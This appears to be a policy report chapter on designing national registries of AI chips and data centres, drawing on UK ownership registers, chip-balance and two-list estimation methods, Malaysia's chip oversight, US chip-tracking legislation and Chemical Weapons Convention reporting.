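Britain began publishing its register in June 2016. Palmer (2017), in *The end of anonymous ownership*, describes it as the world's first open-data register of companies' real owners. Companies must name anyone who holds more than 25 per cent of their shares or votes, or who controls them in some other way. Tax Policy Associates' *50,000 UK companies fail to declare their beneficial owner* gives the example of a British company owned by a Panamanian company that belongs to an oligarch's personal chef. If the oligarch gives the orders, the British company must name the oligarch.

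The registrar, Companies House, at first published what companies told it with little checking. The anti-corruption group Global Witness (2018) analysed the data with volunteer data scientists. They reviewed more than 10 million records and found that 87 per cent of companies had named at least one owner, according to ICIJ's *Loopholes in UK company register show crime can still flourish, study finds* (2018). The register listed about 4,000 owners as under two years old and one as not yet born, according to Comsure's *Analysing the UK Register* (2021).

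Global Witness repeated the exercise a year later. It found 487 companies in circular structures, in which companies appear to control themselves, and 8,872 that named a foreign company as their ultimate owner, which is unlikely to satisfy the law. Tax Research UK's *The UK is still failing to enforce company law* (2019) reports both figures. Global Witness also counted 2,083 owners whom the authorities had disqualified from serving as directors, according to its *UK faces serious corruption and money laundering risks*.

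These counts do not measure the error rate. They can include correct entries, since a disqualified director may lawfully own shares, and they miss false entries that look normal, such as when a criminal persuades a cousin to pose as the owner. Automatic checks like those the EPA runs on emissions reports could have rejected an owner whose birth date was in the future. A compute registry should likewise reject a form that names a company as its own parent.

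### Compulsory identity checks

Parliament responded with the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which let Companies House question suspicious filings, reject or remove them, add warnings to the register and impose fines. It also required directors and controlling owners to prove their identity, usually with a passport or other photo ID. The requirement applied to new appointments from 18 November 2025, and existing directors and owners had up to a year to comply. Each person receives one code to use for every role they hold, so officials can see when the same person controls several companies. They could connect Birch's ten subsidiaries this way.

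By 11 November 2026, 88.1 per cent of companies had met the requirements tied to their annual filing, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). Companies House was pursuing or preparing to pursue another 11.4 per cent. People had verified 12.18 million appointments, or 82.9 per cent of those on the register, which leaves about 2.5 million unverified. Appointments are roles, so someone who directs four companies counts four times.

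*Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reports that only 55 per cent of directors and 42 per cent of controlling owners had verified their identity by the end of June. Much of the later increase occurred because most companies had to comply by the date of their annual filing, and those dates are spread over the year. But companies also had a strong reason to comply, since they cannot submit that filing until all their directors are verified.

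Some verifications are missing by mistake. A director who also controls the company must enter the code once for each role, and ICAEW's *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance* warns accountants that people easily overlook the second entry. Others may be missing because the director does not exist. According to Realtid's *Kalle Anka i styrelsen* (2026), the software company Shareflo found that 56,710 private companies were between one and twelve months late with their annual filing on 1 September 2026, 139 per cent more than a year earlier. Nearly three weeks later, almost 39,000 were still late, and only 5,321 of these showed any sign that their directors had verified themselves for another company.

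Shareflo suspects that many of these directors are not who they claim to be. The same companies had filed on time the year before, which supports this suspicion. But some owners may have abandoned a small business that was not worth the trouble. Applications to close a company rose by 24 per cent in the months after the checks began, according to Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026).

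Companies House's identity checks have two weaknesses that matter for AI chips. A passport proves that a person exists, but not that they control the company, so someone fronting for the real owner would pass. The checks also do not yet cover companies that act as directors or owners of other companies, and Companies House has postponed that step until "a later date", according to Mondaq's *Confirmation Of Delays In IDV Rollout And Software-only Filing Of Accounts* (2026). Large businesses usually own their subsidiaries through other companies, so the delay affects the structures that a compute registry would need to trace.

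### Foreign companies that own British property

Britain created a second register in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, for foreign companies and other foreign entities that own British land. Like a compute registry, it is meant to help officials trace a physical asset to the people behind it. In *Catch me if you can*, Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023) tested how well it worked in England and Wales.

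Researchers compared the Register of Overseas Entities with the Land Registry's list of properties owned by foreign companies. The lists shared no identification number, so they wrote a program to match company names, allowing for small differences in spelling. The program found no match for 5,500 owners.

Some of those owners had registered under a name the program did not recognise. To estimate how many, the researchers searched by hand for a random sample of 100 unmatched owners. They found 13 on the register, which implied about 700 missed matches, or at most about 1,100. From the unmatched owners, they subtracted the 1,100, about 300 who were exempt because they had bought before 1999, and about 800 who had already sold their land. This left a low estimate of 3,400 companies that had broken the law by not registering. The high estimate was 4,900, so between 12 and 17 per cent of the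 foreign owners were missing from the register.

Unregistered companies were only a small part of the problem. Of the 152,000 foreign-owned properties, 109,000 (71 per cent) had essential information about their owners missing or closed to the public. At least 69,000 properties involved trusts, whose details the government withholds. Another 10,600 belonged to companies that had registered but named no owner. Most of these companies probably had no shareholder with a stake large enough to be declared. As Advani and colleagues point out, five sanctioned oligarchs could each own 20 per cent of a company that owned London mansions, and none would have to appear on the register.

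The 71 per cent figure overstates the difficulty for a government compiling a declaration, because the government would be able to see the confidential entries. LSE's *Over two thirds of properties held by overseas shell companies remain anonymous* (2023) gives a more relevant figure, reporting that even law-enforcement agencies did not know the true owners of 54,000 properties, or 35 per cent. The researchers blamed these gaps mainly on the design of the law, and better enforcement would not reveal owners whom the law did not require anyone to name.

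A compute registry could easily avoid two of these design faults. Officials could require the same company and site numbers in chip, land and electricity records, so that nobody had to match records by name. They should also include old purchases. Parliament left out land bought before 1999 because the Land Registry had not systematically recorded where buyers were incorporated, and officials might use the same excuse to leave out chips bought before a registry opened.

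### The United States abandons its register

Congress required most small companies to report their owners when it passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021. The Treasury's financial-crime office, FinCEN, expected more than 32 million companies to report after the requirement took effect in 2024. Unlike the British register, the database was closed to the public.

An interim rule of 26 March 2025 exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners to FinCEN. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete what Americans had already reported, according to U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in a U.S. state must still report, and they need not name American owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial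 Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). If Birch put its chips in ten new Delaware companies, FinCEN would have no record connecting them.

This register had its own statute, unlike the American duty to report AI clusters, but Congress had let the Treasury exempt further kinds of company. On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that the Treasury's FinCEN had used that power to exempt nearly every company Congress meant to cover. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that they also want to stop the deletion of the register's records, which could deprive investigators of evidence. If Congress ever creates a compute registry, it should list the exemptions in the statute itself and set a minimum time for keeping the records.

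### Banks that report mistakes

Under the European Union's Fifth Anti-Money Laundering Directive, banks, accountants and other regulated firms must tell the registrar when the ownership register differs from what they know about a customer's owners. Britain introduced this duty on 10 January 2020, shortly before it left the EU, and kept it afterwards, according to Companies House's *PSC discrepancy reporting* (2022).

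If a bank's records name a different owner from the one on the register, the bank reports the discrepancy to Companies House, which investigates and, if the register is wrong, asks the company to correct it. The bank learns the outcome, but officials do not tell the company that anyone reported it, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Essential Corporate News* (2020).

Requiring banks to report discrepancies in the register is attractive because banks already have to investigate their customers and can refuse to serve those who will not answer. But a bank that relies on the same forged documents as the registrar will find no discrepancy. Nobody appears to have measured how much more accurate a register became after the duty began, so the argument for it is plausible but untested.

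Lenders could do something similar for AI chips. A bank that accepts 5,000 H100s as security for a loan will want their serial numbers and proof that the borrower owns them. If the borrower has registered only 3,000, the bank could expose the difference, but only if it can see what the borrower reported. A registry closed to outsiders would therefore have to let lenders check their own customers' entries.

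### Public access after the EU court ruling

Global Witness said it could not have made any of its 2018 findings without open data. Advani and colleagues also used public records to estimate how many foreign owners had failed to register. Both analyses cost the registrar very little. But exposing errors did not correct them, and seven years passed between Global Witness's first analysis and compulsory identity checks.

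The EU had also required its members to open their ownership registers to everyone. On 22 November 2022, in two cases from Luxembourg, the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement because it interfered too much with owners' privacy and the protection of their personal data. The court accepted that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information. Several countries soon closed their registers to the general public, and 2024 EU legislation gives access to people who can show such an interest.

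Privacy is a serious concern because a register that names wealthy people may help kidnappers and blackmailers. Britain considers applications to hide owners at risk case by case. Early in the register's life, officials had agreed to hide about 30 owners, according to Open Government Partnership's *What Does the UK Beneficial Ownership Data Show Us?*. That is a tiny number among millions of companies, although some people at risk may not have known they could apply.

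Access on request protects more people but can discourage the researchers who find mistakes. Since August 2025 anyone who meets certain conditions has been able to apply for the trust information in Britain's overseas register, but researchers cannot use these applications to look for patterns across tens of thousands of properties. By the end of March 2026 Companies House had received 27 applications and approved eight.

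The court's reasoning is less of an obstacle for a compute registry, because most entries would concern companies and machines. The stronger objection is security, since a public list of large clusters would also help spies and saboteurs. The government could still publish which companies belong to the same group, withhold their addresses and chip counts, and let vetted researchers examine the full data.

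### Remedies with measured effects

Companies House's power to question and remove entries has produced the clearest results. By March 2026 it had removed 151,000 registered office addresses that companies were misusing. A company that loses its address this way must supply a proper one or face removal from the register. Between April and October 2026 the registrar also blocked more than 4,200 suspicious filings, including over 2,700 attempts to form a company. These figures don't show how much false or suspicious material remains.

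Identity checks have had a measurable but narrower effect. They led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, and there were 68 per cent more changes of director in the week before the deadline than a year earlier. Many people evidently updated their records when they had to prove their identity. There is no comparable evidence that the checks exposed many people who secretly controlled a company through someone else.

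Fines are harder to assess because Companies House has imposed so few large ones. In a trial that began in February 2025, it warned 1,354 companies that had repeatedly failed to file. About two-thirds later received a penalty, so the warning alone did not persuade most of them to file. Courts have convicted 131 people or companies of failing to file in cases where unverified identity made the offence worse. The fines totalled £32,745, an average of about £250, which would deter an owner of AI chips even less than the $500 fine in Texas.

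The fines for foreign landowners were larger, totalling £23 million across 445 notices for failing to register. Companies House later reversed, waived or wrote off 144 of the notices, because some should not have been sent and, in other cases, the company had since registered or dissolved. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much the government collected.

The ban on property deals probably did more. An unregistered foreign company cannot easily sell, lease or borrow against its land. The number of companies on the register rose from 19,790 the day after the January 2023 deadline to 28,897 by August, though some of the increase may be paperwork that officials were still processing. The ban has little effect on an owner who plans to keep the land for decades. It would work better for AI chips, because they lose value quickly and companies often borrow to buy them. A registry could require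 proof of registration before any sale of the chips or any loan secured on them.

None of this shows how many entries name the wrong controller. Random checks, which Advani and colleagues recommend, would give an estimate. A compute registry could choose 200 chip owners at random each year and use contracts, board minutes and bank records to trace who controls them. If investigators found that 10 entries named the wrong controller, the error rate would be about 5 per cent, with a likely range of 3 to 9 per cent.

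## Finding what the register missed

Random checks can catch wrong entries in a register but cannot find a hall of chips that nobody entered. To look for missing chips, a government has to compare the register with records that did not come from the companies' reports. It can work out how many chips should be in the country and estimate how many sites are missing by comparing two incomplete lists.

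### Balancing the chips

A warehouse manager adds deliveries to the opening stock, subtracts what has left, and compares the result with what is on the shelves. Officials can do the same for a whole country. Suppose it starts the year with 400,000 AI chips, imports 250,000, re-exports 30,000 and scraps 20,000. It should then have

400,000 + 250,000 − 30,000 − 20,000 = 600,000 chips.

If operators report only 552,000 chips, 48,000 are unexplained, or 8 per cent of the expected total. A country that makes its own AI chips would also have to add domestic production to the expected total.

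The gap may have several causes at once, most of them innocent.

| Possible cause | How officials could check |
|---|---|
| Chips that arrived in December are still in boxes | Compare delivery notes with the next round of reports |
| Failed chips went back to the manufacturer | Ask for the return papers |
| Owners have clusters too small to report | Look up sales to small buyers |
| A company reported servers instead of chips | Compare its figure with the site's IT power |
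| The opening figure was too high | Recheck older sales and disposals |
| Smugglers took chips abroad | Visit the importers and ask to see the chips |
| An owner hid a cluster | Search electricity records and satellite images |

One mistake on a form can account for most of the gap. If a company with 48,000 H100s in eight-chip servers enters the number of servers instead of the number of chips, it reports 6,000, and the total is 42,000 chips too low.

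The opening figure is the weakest part of the calculation in a register's first year, because it is an estimate. If the 400,000 could be wrong by 10 per cent in either direction, the true shortfall could be anywhere between 8,000 and 88,000 chips. An 8 per cent gap would be much more worrying in the fifth year, because officials would have checked the opening figure several times by then.

Until someone explains the 48,000 chips missing from operators' reports, it would be better to keep them on a separate line. If officials started the next year with only the 552,000 reported chips, the accounts would balance, but nobody would still be looking for the rest.

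It also helps to calculate the balance separately for each chip model and importer. If one company imported 45,000 of the missing chips, officials know whom to visit. If the missing chips came through 900 buyers, late or careless reporting is more likely.

A gap of zero would not prove the register is complete. Smuggled chips are missing from the import figures, and their owners probably won't report them either. A hidden cluster could also go unnoticed if two companies both reported another cluster of the same size.

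### Estimating from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have tags. Officials can use the same method with two lists of sites. Suppose the register has 180 AI data centres, the grid operator's list has 160, and 144 appear on both. The register therefore contains 144 of the grid operator's 160 sites, or 90 per cent. If it contains the same share of all the country's sites, the total is

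180 × 160 ÷ 144 = 200,

and 20 sites are missing from the register.

Sixteen of those 20 are on the grid operator's list, so officials can write to them immediately. The formula estimates that four more sites are on neither list. Chance alone could change the total by about five, but bad lists can cause much larger errors.

The estimate is reliable only if the two lists are independent, meaning that a site missing from one list is no more likely than other sites to be missing from the second. In practice, the same sites tend to be missing from both. For example, there might be another 40 small clusters in universities and office buildings. The grid operator has no separate record of them because they share the building's electricity connection, and their owners have never heard of the register. The formula would still give 200 sites and 90 per cent coverage, but the true total would be 240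 and coverage only 75 per cent.

The error is worse if officials built the register by writing to everyone on the grid operator's list. Nearly every site on that list would then appear in the register, and coverage would seem close to 100 per cent no matter how many sites the list left out.

Poor matching has the opposite effect. If the two lists give different company names for nine of the shared sites and a clerk fails to connect them, the overlap falls to 135, the estimated total rises to 213, and coverage appears to be 84 per cent. Before comparing the lists, officials also need to remove cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres from the grid operator's list, since each would otherwise look like an unregistered AI site.

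A third list can show whether the first estimate was too optimistic. If four of 200 sites are on neither list, a random sample of 50 sites from building permits should include about one that is on neither. If it includes 12 such sites, the register and the grid operator's list are missing the same kinds of site.

Officials can learn more by combining the site estimate with the chip balance. In these examples, the 20 missing sites would need to hold an average of 2,400 chips each to explain the 48,000 missing chips, compared with an average of about 3,100 at registered sites. Small server rooms alone can't explain the whole gap, so officials should look for large unregistered sites, mistakes in existing reports, or chips that have left the country.

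### How good are the outside records?

Sellers' records are the best check on the number of chips, because a few companies design nearly all of them. But Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips in its dataset to a named company. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of these to China and the rest to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They think researchers could trace many of these chips with more work, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That many chips would still be enough for several very large hidden clusters.

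Sellers usually know the first buyer, but may lose track of the chips when that buyer resells them. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers install to monitor their chips, could help because it can estimate where each chip is. But Nvidia does not automatically receive locations from every customer who uses it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

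Nvidia has since announced that it will make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It will also inspect some customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5 per cent of the number in Epoch AI's dataset. Nvidia has not said what will happen to customers who refuse.

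International product codes are too broad for customs records to show how many AI servers a country has imported. Heading 8471, for example, covers laptops as well as AI servers. Officials can pick out likely AI servers by their declared value, since eight H100s alone would cost about $250,000 at the draft treaty's price, but a smuggler can declare a false value. Countries may add their own digits to the international codes, and a separate code for AI servers would give officials a usable count of imports from the day it took effect, but not of earlier shipments.

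Trade records have revealed only a small part of the smuggling that researchers suspect. Tom's Hardware reports that the non-profit research group C4ADS examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving through regional trade routes. That would buy about 430 H100s, while Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers took at least 100,000 into China. C4ADS's result is useful evidence about routes and companies, but not about how many chips were smuggled.

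Grid records are better for finding sites than for counting chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady 10-megawatt load could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a chip factory. At 100 kilowatts, a data centre would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers in the United States. A grid operator's list can therefore give officials good leads on large sites, but a small cluster would be very hard to pick out.

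Building permits record a site's address and developer, often years before any chips arrive, but the developer may never finish the building. In Malaysia, only 55 of 117 approved data-centre projects had begun operating by November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA, so a register based on approvals would have listed more than twice as many sites as were running.

Satellite images can help confirm which sites above about 10 megawatts exist. A data centre of that size fits in about 2,000 square metres, and its cooling towers stand out because few buildings that small have them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey that found cooling towers at 43 per cent of very large commercial buildings and 3 per cent of the others. They caution that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis and assumes nobody is hiding the site. They cannot rule out deliberately concealed clusters of 10,000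 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's public data combine several of these sources. Its list of owners is a reasonable check on the largest companies in a register. Its list of sites covers far fewer chips, so there could easily be sites missing from both the list and the register. Still, any site on the list that is missing from the register needs an explanation.

### Malaysia tries to find out what it has

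Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026 that the government did not know who was importing Nvidia's AI chips. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, he had asked the United States for a list of the buyers so that officials could record them and check whether they later shipped the chips elsewhere.

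The government probably knows more about chips leaving the country. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or ship them through Malaysia, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia acts to avoid US sanctions amid escalating global AI chip war* (2025). These permits could supply the re-export figure for a chip balance, though they would not cover smuggled chips. In November 2026 Johari said that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports and would need shipping manifests to act. For now, the government appears to lack reliable figures for its opening stock and imports, so it cannot calculate how many chips should still be in the country.

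Johari announced a plan on 12 November to collect some of this information. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes it as applying to companies planning to build data centres, which would disclose the operator, the location and the number of AI chips they were bringing in. The Vanguard USA describes a broader legal duty on data centres to disclose their electricity use and the chips they import. Neither description makes clear whether the 55 existing sites would have to report the chips they already have. If they report only new imports, the government will still not know the total number of chips in the country.

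The Jakarta Post reports that Johari later said companies would have to disclose only chips subject to US export controls. That suits the immediate aim of satisfying Washington, but it would leave gaps in a national inventory, which might omit Chinese-designed AI chips. The register's coverage would also change whenever US officials revised their list of controlled chips. Malaysia could avoid both problems by setting a threshold in computing speed that applied to every manufacturer's chips.

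The trade ministry also lacks information from operators about their Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the Malaysian newspaper The Star that this was understandable, because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. He added that landlords may not know who ultimately uses their tenants' chips.

Tom's Hardware reports that in April the Malaysian landlord of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over suspected chip smuggling, ended the company's contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. If that figure is IT power, the capacity could serve about 53,000 H100s. The landlord would know that a tenant had left, but might not know where any chips went next. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company has counted every chip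 Megaspeed deployed. A Malaysian register with serial numbers would let officials check that claim for the chips in Malaysia.

A new US rule gives landlords a reason to ask tenants about their customers. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know provides Chinese companies with more than a certain amount of computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million on the US government's performance scale, or about 760 H100s. An exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. A landlord that never asks could therefore find it difficult to get more chips.

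The same rule requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). US officials will therefore soon have a good record of new lawful shipments to Malaysia, probably a better one than the Malaysian government has.

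If the United States supplies its list of buyers, Malaysia's ministry should collect operators' reports first and then compare them with the list, rather than copy the list into the register. A copied register would provide no independent check, because it would match the American list almost perfectly even if both were missing thousands of chips. A large mismatch would be embarrassing but useful, because officials could correct it before another government found it.

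### Sites run by foreign companies

American companies run much of the computing capacity in many countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, using public information. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56 per cent.

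Richardson and colleagues put the total foreign share at about 53 per cent of investment value. This is slightly too high, because it appears to add the 48 per cent run by American companies to the 5 per cent run by Chinese ones, and some of those Chinese companies were operating in China. They confirmed domestic operators for another 11 per cent. They found no operator for the remaining 36 per cent, partly because some of the projects were still plans.

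The figures are rough for several other reasons. Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction. They began by asking an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", which may have found well-publicised government schemes more often than ordinary private data centres. They also used investment as a proxy for computing capacity, though a dollar buys different amounts of construction in different countries.

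A government can normally require anyone who runs a site on its territory to report the chips there, so a country can declare those chips even if the operator is foreign. It may struggle to check the operator's reports if the contracts and serial numbers are kept at a head office abroad. But the operator's home government may be able to demand those records, because states generally have some authority over their own companies overseas. Malaysia, for example, could ask the US government to compare what an American operator reported to Malaysia with the operator's monthly report to the US.

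Researchers spent months on these projects and still could not identify the operators of 36 per cent of them. A government that relies on public sources to fill its register may be left with similar gaps. A planning office or grid company could often identify the operator from its files.

### What American chip tracking would add

Congress may soon require companies to track AI chips after export. Under the original *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), every advanced AI chip would have needed a way to verify its location before it could be exported, starting within 180 days of the law's passage. A House committee approved a milder version 42–0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that this version did not force companies to build in location tracking and could accept their existing security practices.

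*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a later version from June, would give the Commerce Department a year to set the requirements. Companies could meet them with regular on-site inventories, periodic statements from a trusted company that it could account for all its chips, or signals between each chip and a server at a known location.

The signalling method locates a chip by how long it takes to reply to a server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds must be within about 400 kilometres of the server. A chip that replied to a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly could not be in China, but it could be in Singapore. This is precise enough to detect many smuggled chips, but a register would still need the operator's report to record which building a chip is in.

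The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account. Nvidia later decided to require Fleet Intelligence for foreign neoclouds, which makes it harder to argue that tracking is impossible.

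By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, according to unnamed people quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure had a good chance of becoming law, but it had not yet passed and the final text was still to come.

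The most useful part of the June version for a national inventory lets the Commerce Department keep a record of exported chips, with the location and current user of each. The department could require designers, sellers, exporters and others to supply the information. If the department shared the record, Malaysia could compare it with operators' reports chip by chip. But the text provides only that the department "may" keep the record, so a future administration could decide not to.

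The tracking requirement would also apply only when a company exported a chip or transferred it abroad, so chips that reached Malaysia in 2025 and stayed with the same owner might remain untracked. The June text excludes chips inside the United States, so the American government could have better records of Nvidia's chips in Malaysia than of those in Texas.

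## How states turn treaty duties into national reporting

Malaysia is planning its register mainly to satisfy one trading partner. An agreement on AI chips would make many governments set up registers at about the same time, including some with no law that lets officials question a data-centre operator. Two older systems give an idea of how long this can take. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a disarmament treaty with 193 member states, took effect in April 1997. Resolution 1540, adopted by the UN Security Council in 2004, obliges every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. Under both, a state has to pass domestic laws before it can meet its international obligations.

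### What the chemical treaty asks of a government

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons but not the chemicals themselves, because companies also use many of them to make ink, medicines and pesticides. Governments therefore have to keep track of those companies. According to *National Implementation Measures*, a legislative guide for states by the London non-profit VERTIC, Article VII requires each state to adopt the necessary measures, especially criminal laws. Each state must also tell the treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, what it has done.

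Article VII also requires every state to have a national authority, and governments have set theirs up differently. President Clinton gave the role to the State Department (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, 2006). Britain's authority is in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which must report to Parliament every year on how the Chemical Weapons Act is working (*Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes a joint meeting of ministries in central government, with further arrangements at local level.

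The OPCW lists the minimum that a country's law must contain, even if the country has no chemical industry. The law needs definitions, controls on the listed chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, a rule that citizens can be prosecuted for offences they commit abroad, a power to issue regulations, and a national authority. States with plants to declare need further provisions, including powers to demand production figures and let inspectors in.

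Article VI covers the yearly declarations. A state has 90 days after the end of each year to declare what its industry did. It must also send forecasts for the coming year, 90 days before the year begins for the most dangerous chemicals and 60 days before for the next two groups.

### From an American plant to The Hague

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how likely they are to end up in weapons. It also covers ordinary organic chemicals made in large amounts. Sites can handle larger amounts of the less dangerous chemicals without declaring them. The American declaration goes through the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also surveyed AI developers in 2024.

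| Group | Example | A US site must declare if its yearly total exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone, a solvent | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

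CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 712*, a copy of the federal rules, gives the Schedule 1 limit. The *Chemical Weapons ConventionRegulations* themselves give the Schedule 3 limit, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* page gives the limits for other organic chemicals.

A company that doesn't know which group its product belongs to can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security, which must answer a complete request within 10 working days. The site's owner, operator or a senior manager files the forms on paper or online, according to the Bureau's *General Information Regarding Declaration, Reporting, and Advance Notification Requirements*. That wording resembles California's "owner or operator" clause, which could leave two companies each waiting for the other to file. It probably causes less trouble at a chemical plant, where one firm usually owns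 and runs the equipment, than it would in a data hall where tenants own the chips.

Each group has its own set of forms. A plant that made Schedule 1 chemicals files a certification and a series of forms numbered from 1-1. The eCFR's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 712* sets the deadline for these at 28 February, and the other two schedules have the same deadline. The Bureau processes the forms and passes the data to the State Department, which reviews the data and sends them to the OPCW by 31 March. In 2025 the United States sent most of its declaration on 28 March, four weeks after the companies' deadline.

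Four weeks leaves little time for checking. Companies have 30 working days, or six weeks, to answer the Bureau's questions about their compliance. If officials query an odd figure on 1 March, the answer may arrive after the declaration has gone to The Hague, and officials would then have to correct the declaration. The shorter deadlines in the Bureau's 2024 AI draft would suit a treaty better.

The yearly cycle also leaves the OPCW working from old data for the first three months of each year. To avoid unnecessary inspections in early 2027, the Bureau lets the operator of a plant that makes other organic chemicals report on a short form, by 14 December, that the plant will stay under the 200-tonne limit in 2026. A compute registry could use a similar form for a data hall whose operator has sold its chips.

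### Three years late

The United States ratified the CWC in 1997 but sent no industry declaration until the spring of 2000, nearly three years late. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* gives July 1997 as the deadline for the first declaration. The treaty's text allows only 30 days after it takes effect, which would put the deadline in late May.

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
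|---|---|---|
| Treaty takes effect | April 1997 | |
| President signs the implementing act | October 1998 | 18 |
| Executive order tells agencies to write rules | June 1999 | 8 |
| Commerce Department issues its rules | December 1999 | 6 |
| Companies' first declarations fall due | March 2000 | 3 |
| First US industry declaration reaches the OPCW | By 8 May 2000 | 1 |

Companies therefore had three of the 36 months. Politicians and officials used nearly all the rest, and the Arms Control Association blames "years of delay and bureaucratic wrangling" between agencies. The government took comments on a draft in the summer of 1999. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999), as the Bureau was then called, then issued an interim rule. It bound companies from the day it appeared, though the public could comment for another month.

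Even the 2000 declaration was incomplete. It covered 84 sites that handled the more sensitive chemicals, while the Commerce Department was still processing an estimated 475 others, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000). Starting with the most dangerous sites was sensible, and a compute registry could start with the largest clusters for the same reason.

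Because of the delay, the OPCW could not inspect American plants in 1999 as planned, and it moved some of the visits to other countries. By May 2000 it had carried out more than 300 industrial inspections outside the United States, some at foreign subsidiaries of American firms. Other governments resented that their industries faced more inspections than America's did. The Commerce Department then said it lacked the money and staff to host as many inspections as the OPCW wanted, and refused to receive more than one team at a time.

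The United States had both the lawyers and the chemical plants to declare, and despite the delay it built a lasting reporting system. U.S. Congress's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* provides for civil and criminal penalties and lets the government take away a violator's export privileges. American companies still file declarations every year, whereas the duty to report AI clusters ended along with the executive order that created it.

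### Offices, laws and punctual declarations

The easiest requirement is to have a national authority, which a government can meet by giving an existing official a new title. By 31 July 2025, all of the OPCW's 193 members except Somalia had one, according to its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

Passing laws has taken much longer. Twenty-eight years after the treaty took effect, 130 states (67 per cent) had laws covering the whole minimum list, 36 had laws covering part of it, and 27 had reported none. These figures depend on what governments tell the OPCW. Some governments reported fewer measures in 2025 than they had before, and several corrected their answers when the OPCW asked why. The OPCW attributes such discrepancies partly to poor record-keeping, and says a number of governments have no full overview of their own laws on the subject.

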